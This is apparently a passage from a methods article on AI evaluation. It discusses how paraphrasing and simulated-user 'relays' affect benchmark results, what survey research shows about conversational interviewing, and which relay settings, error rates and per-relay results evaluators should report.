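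Intent explained about 20% of the variation in the answers of the two smaller Llama models and about 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. The smaller models' answers mostly varied at random. Asked how many bicycles cross a bridge, Llama 3.2 3B gave much the same range of numbers for mornings, evenings and weekends, with an MU of 0.93. Wording explained 69% of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's answers to a question about the monthly hours a city department spends coordinating events. Some phrasings of the same intent drew answers of around 40, and others drew many above 100.

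To summarise the result, they first compute the share of explained variation that comes from intent, MVS = IS/(IS + AS), and then combine it with IS:

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS).

MVS alone would be misleading. The smaller models scored higher on it, because a model that hardly responds to the prompt also hardly responds to its wording. The combined index was higher for the larger models, though Llama 70B scored only modestly higher than Gemma 12B. None of these measures depends on whether an answer is right, so a model that is consistently wrong can get a perfect score.

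Two annotators checked 200 of the paraphrases. One judged that 95% kept the intent and the other 91%, which Kunievsky and Evans take as strong evidence that the method works. But the annotators rarely agreed on which paraphrases were bad. Of the 25 that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only 3, and Cohen's kappa was 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans rightly say that kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, but the disagreement still leaves the rate of meaning drift between 1.5% and 12.5%.

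They accept that some drift remains and argue that it affects all models equally, since all received the same paraphrases. This is doubtful because a model that responds strongly to intent will also respond strongly when a paraphrase accidentally changes the intent, and the analysis will record its correct response as sensitivity to wording. If 5% of paraphrases drifted as far from the original as one intent is from another, this would add about 5 percentage points to the AS of a model with an IS of 50%, but only 2 points for a model with an IS of 20%. Some of the larger models' apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore reflect good comprehension.

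### Fixed wording or permitted clarification

All these designs treat variation between relays as a nuisance, and the simplest way to avoid it is to forbid relays from changing anything. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether interviewers should follow such a rule. Fowler and Mangione defended standardised interviewing, in which interviewers read each question exactly as written and leave its interpretation to the respondent, so that differences between interviewers can't affect the answers. Suchman and Jordan objected that people can understand the same words differently, and that they need ordinary conversation to work out what a question means.

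Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, tested the two positions in a laboratory. Respondents answered questions from government surveys using fictional scenarios, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Some interviewers gave no clarification, while others explained the official definitions in their own words whenever they thought a respondent needed them. Both methods gave nearly perfect accuracy when the scenario was straightforward, but clarification improved accuracy when the scenario was unusual. Conrad and Schober's later paper, *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, gives the example of someone who has bought a lamp and has to say whether they bought furniture.

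In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), interviewers questioned a national sample twice. People changed their answers more often when the second interview was conversational than when it was standardised, and the reasons they gave fitted the official definitions better. The conversational interviews took longer.

The remaining worry was that freer interviewers would differ more from one another. Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-interviewer correlation ρ, the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If each interviewer conducts b interviews, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor of about

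1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Even a small ρ matters when b is large. In the retail experiment, the simulator accounts for about 0.7% of the variance in a single conversation's outcome, but with 115 conversations per simulator the factor is 1.8. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, found that clarification improved the answers in a national face-to-face survey without substantially or frequently raising ρ.

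This evidence favours allowing relays to clarify, but it comes from surveys, which differ from most AI evaluations in who knows what. The survey interviewer knows the definitions and the respondent knows the facts, so explaining what counts as furniture doesn't reveal what the person bought. A relay in an ability test may know the answer or hold information that the model is supposed to ask for. In the tablet question, if the 24-hour period is missing and the model asks about it, the relay should be able to supply it but shouldn't add that she has one tablet left.

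Language models often fail to show this restraint. Jain and Sandhu told their simulated users to wait until the agent asked for information, but giving it too soon was still the most common error. One simulated user opened a conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

Fixed wording is better for a complete and unambiguous question, since clarification can add little and may hint at the answer. Clarification is necessary when the test measures how a model handles an incomplete request, as with a medical chatbot that should ask about other symptoms. The evaluator can limit the risk of hints by writing down beforehand which facts the relay may reveal and what must prompt it to reveal them, then comparing the model's results under these rules with its results under fixed wording.

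### What to report

Other researchers can judge a relay's effect only if the evaluator publishes at least the relay's exact version, instructions and settings. Small changes in these may matter. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of business agents, the simulated customer broke the rules of the conversation on 4 of 50 tasks. After the researchers rewrote its prompt to specify the order of its actions, it broke none. The improvement could be luck, since all four violations would fall under one prompt or the other about one time in eight even if the prompts were equally good. But a reader who knew only the simulator's name couldn't consider whether the prompt had made a difference. Jain and Sandhu disclose that their simulated user, Sonnet 4.6, ran without extended thinking because their software failed to pass on the setting, which may have affected how well it played the role.

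Tran's library gives simple edits a name and a seed so that anyone can recreate the same text, but it doesn't guarantee this for edits that a language model writes. For model-written edits, the evaluator has to save and publish the exact text the target model received, including every turn of a conversation, because the instructions alone aren't enough to reproduce it.

Saved records also help researchers find technical faults. When Anand asked judge models to score the same answers repeatedly, 99.8% of the repeated scores were at first identical, because the service was returning stored responses instead of running the judge again. This would have made run noise appear to be zero. He noticed only because he had logged each response's identifier.

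Evaluators should also report rejected rewrites and the reasons for rejecting them, because filtering changes which questions remain in the test. The number of conversations the evaluator discarded and reran is useful for the same reason.

An evaluation should report the relay's error rates separately from the target model's score, because the score may not reveal the relay's errors. On the telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the user, although Sonnet followed every applicable rule of its role in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 73.7%. When users volunteered information too early, the agent's success rate hardly changed, but the agent needed about one fewer tool call on average in successful conversations, so it passed an easier test than the designers intended.

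Measurements of relay error rates also contain errors. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules that Jain and Sandhu used and also judged whether the users had followed them. A mechanical check of the telecom conversations found 54 in which the user had failed to take a required action. In 23 of these, Opus had judged that the user followed every rule. An evaluator should therefore report who or what counted the errors and how well the count agreed with human judgments or a mechanical check.

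Finally, readers need the results for each relay as well as the average. *AppWorld-UL* describes the spread between its simulated users as minimal, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But in its table, the agent completed 39.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5, a difference that matters to a reader comparing two agents 3 points apart. Evaluators also need to report the number of runs behind each figure, because without it readers can't separate a relay's effect from variation between runs. Anand's audit of 628 papers on AI found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.
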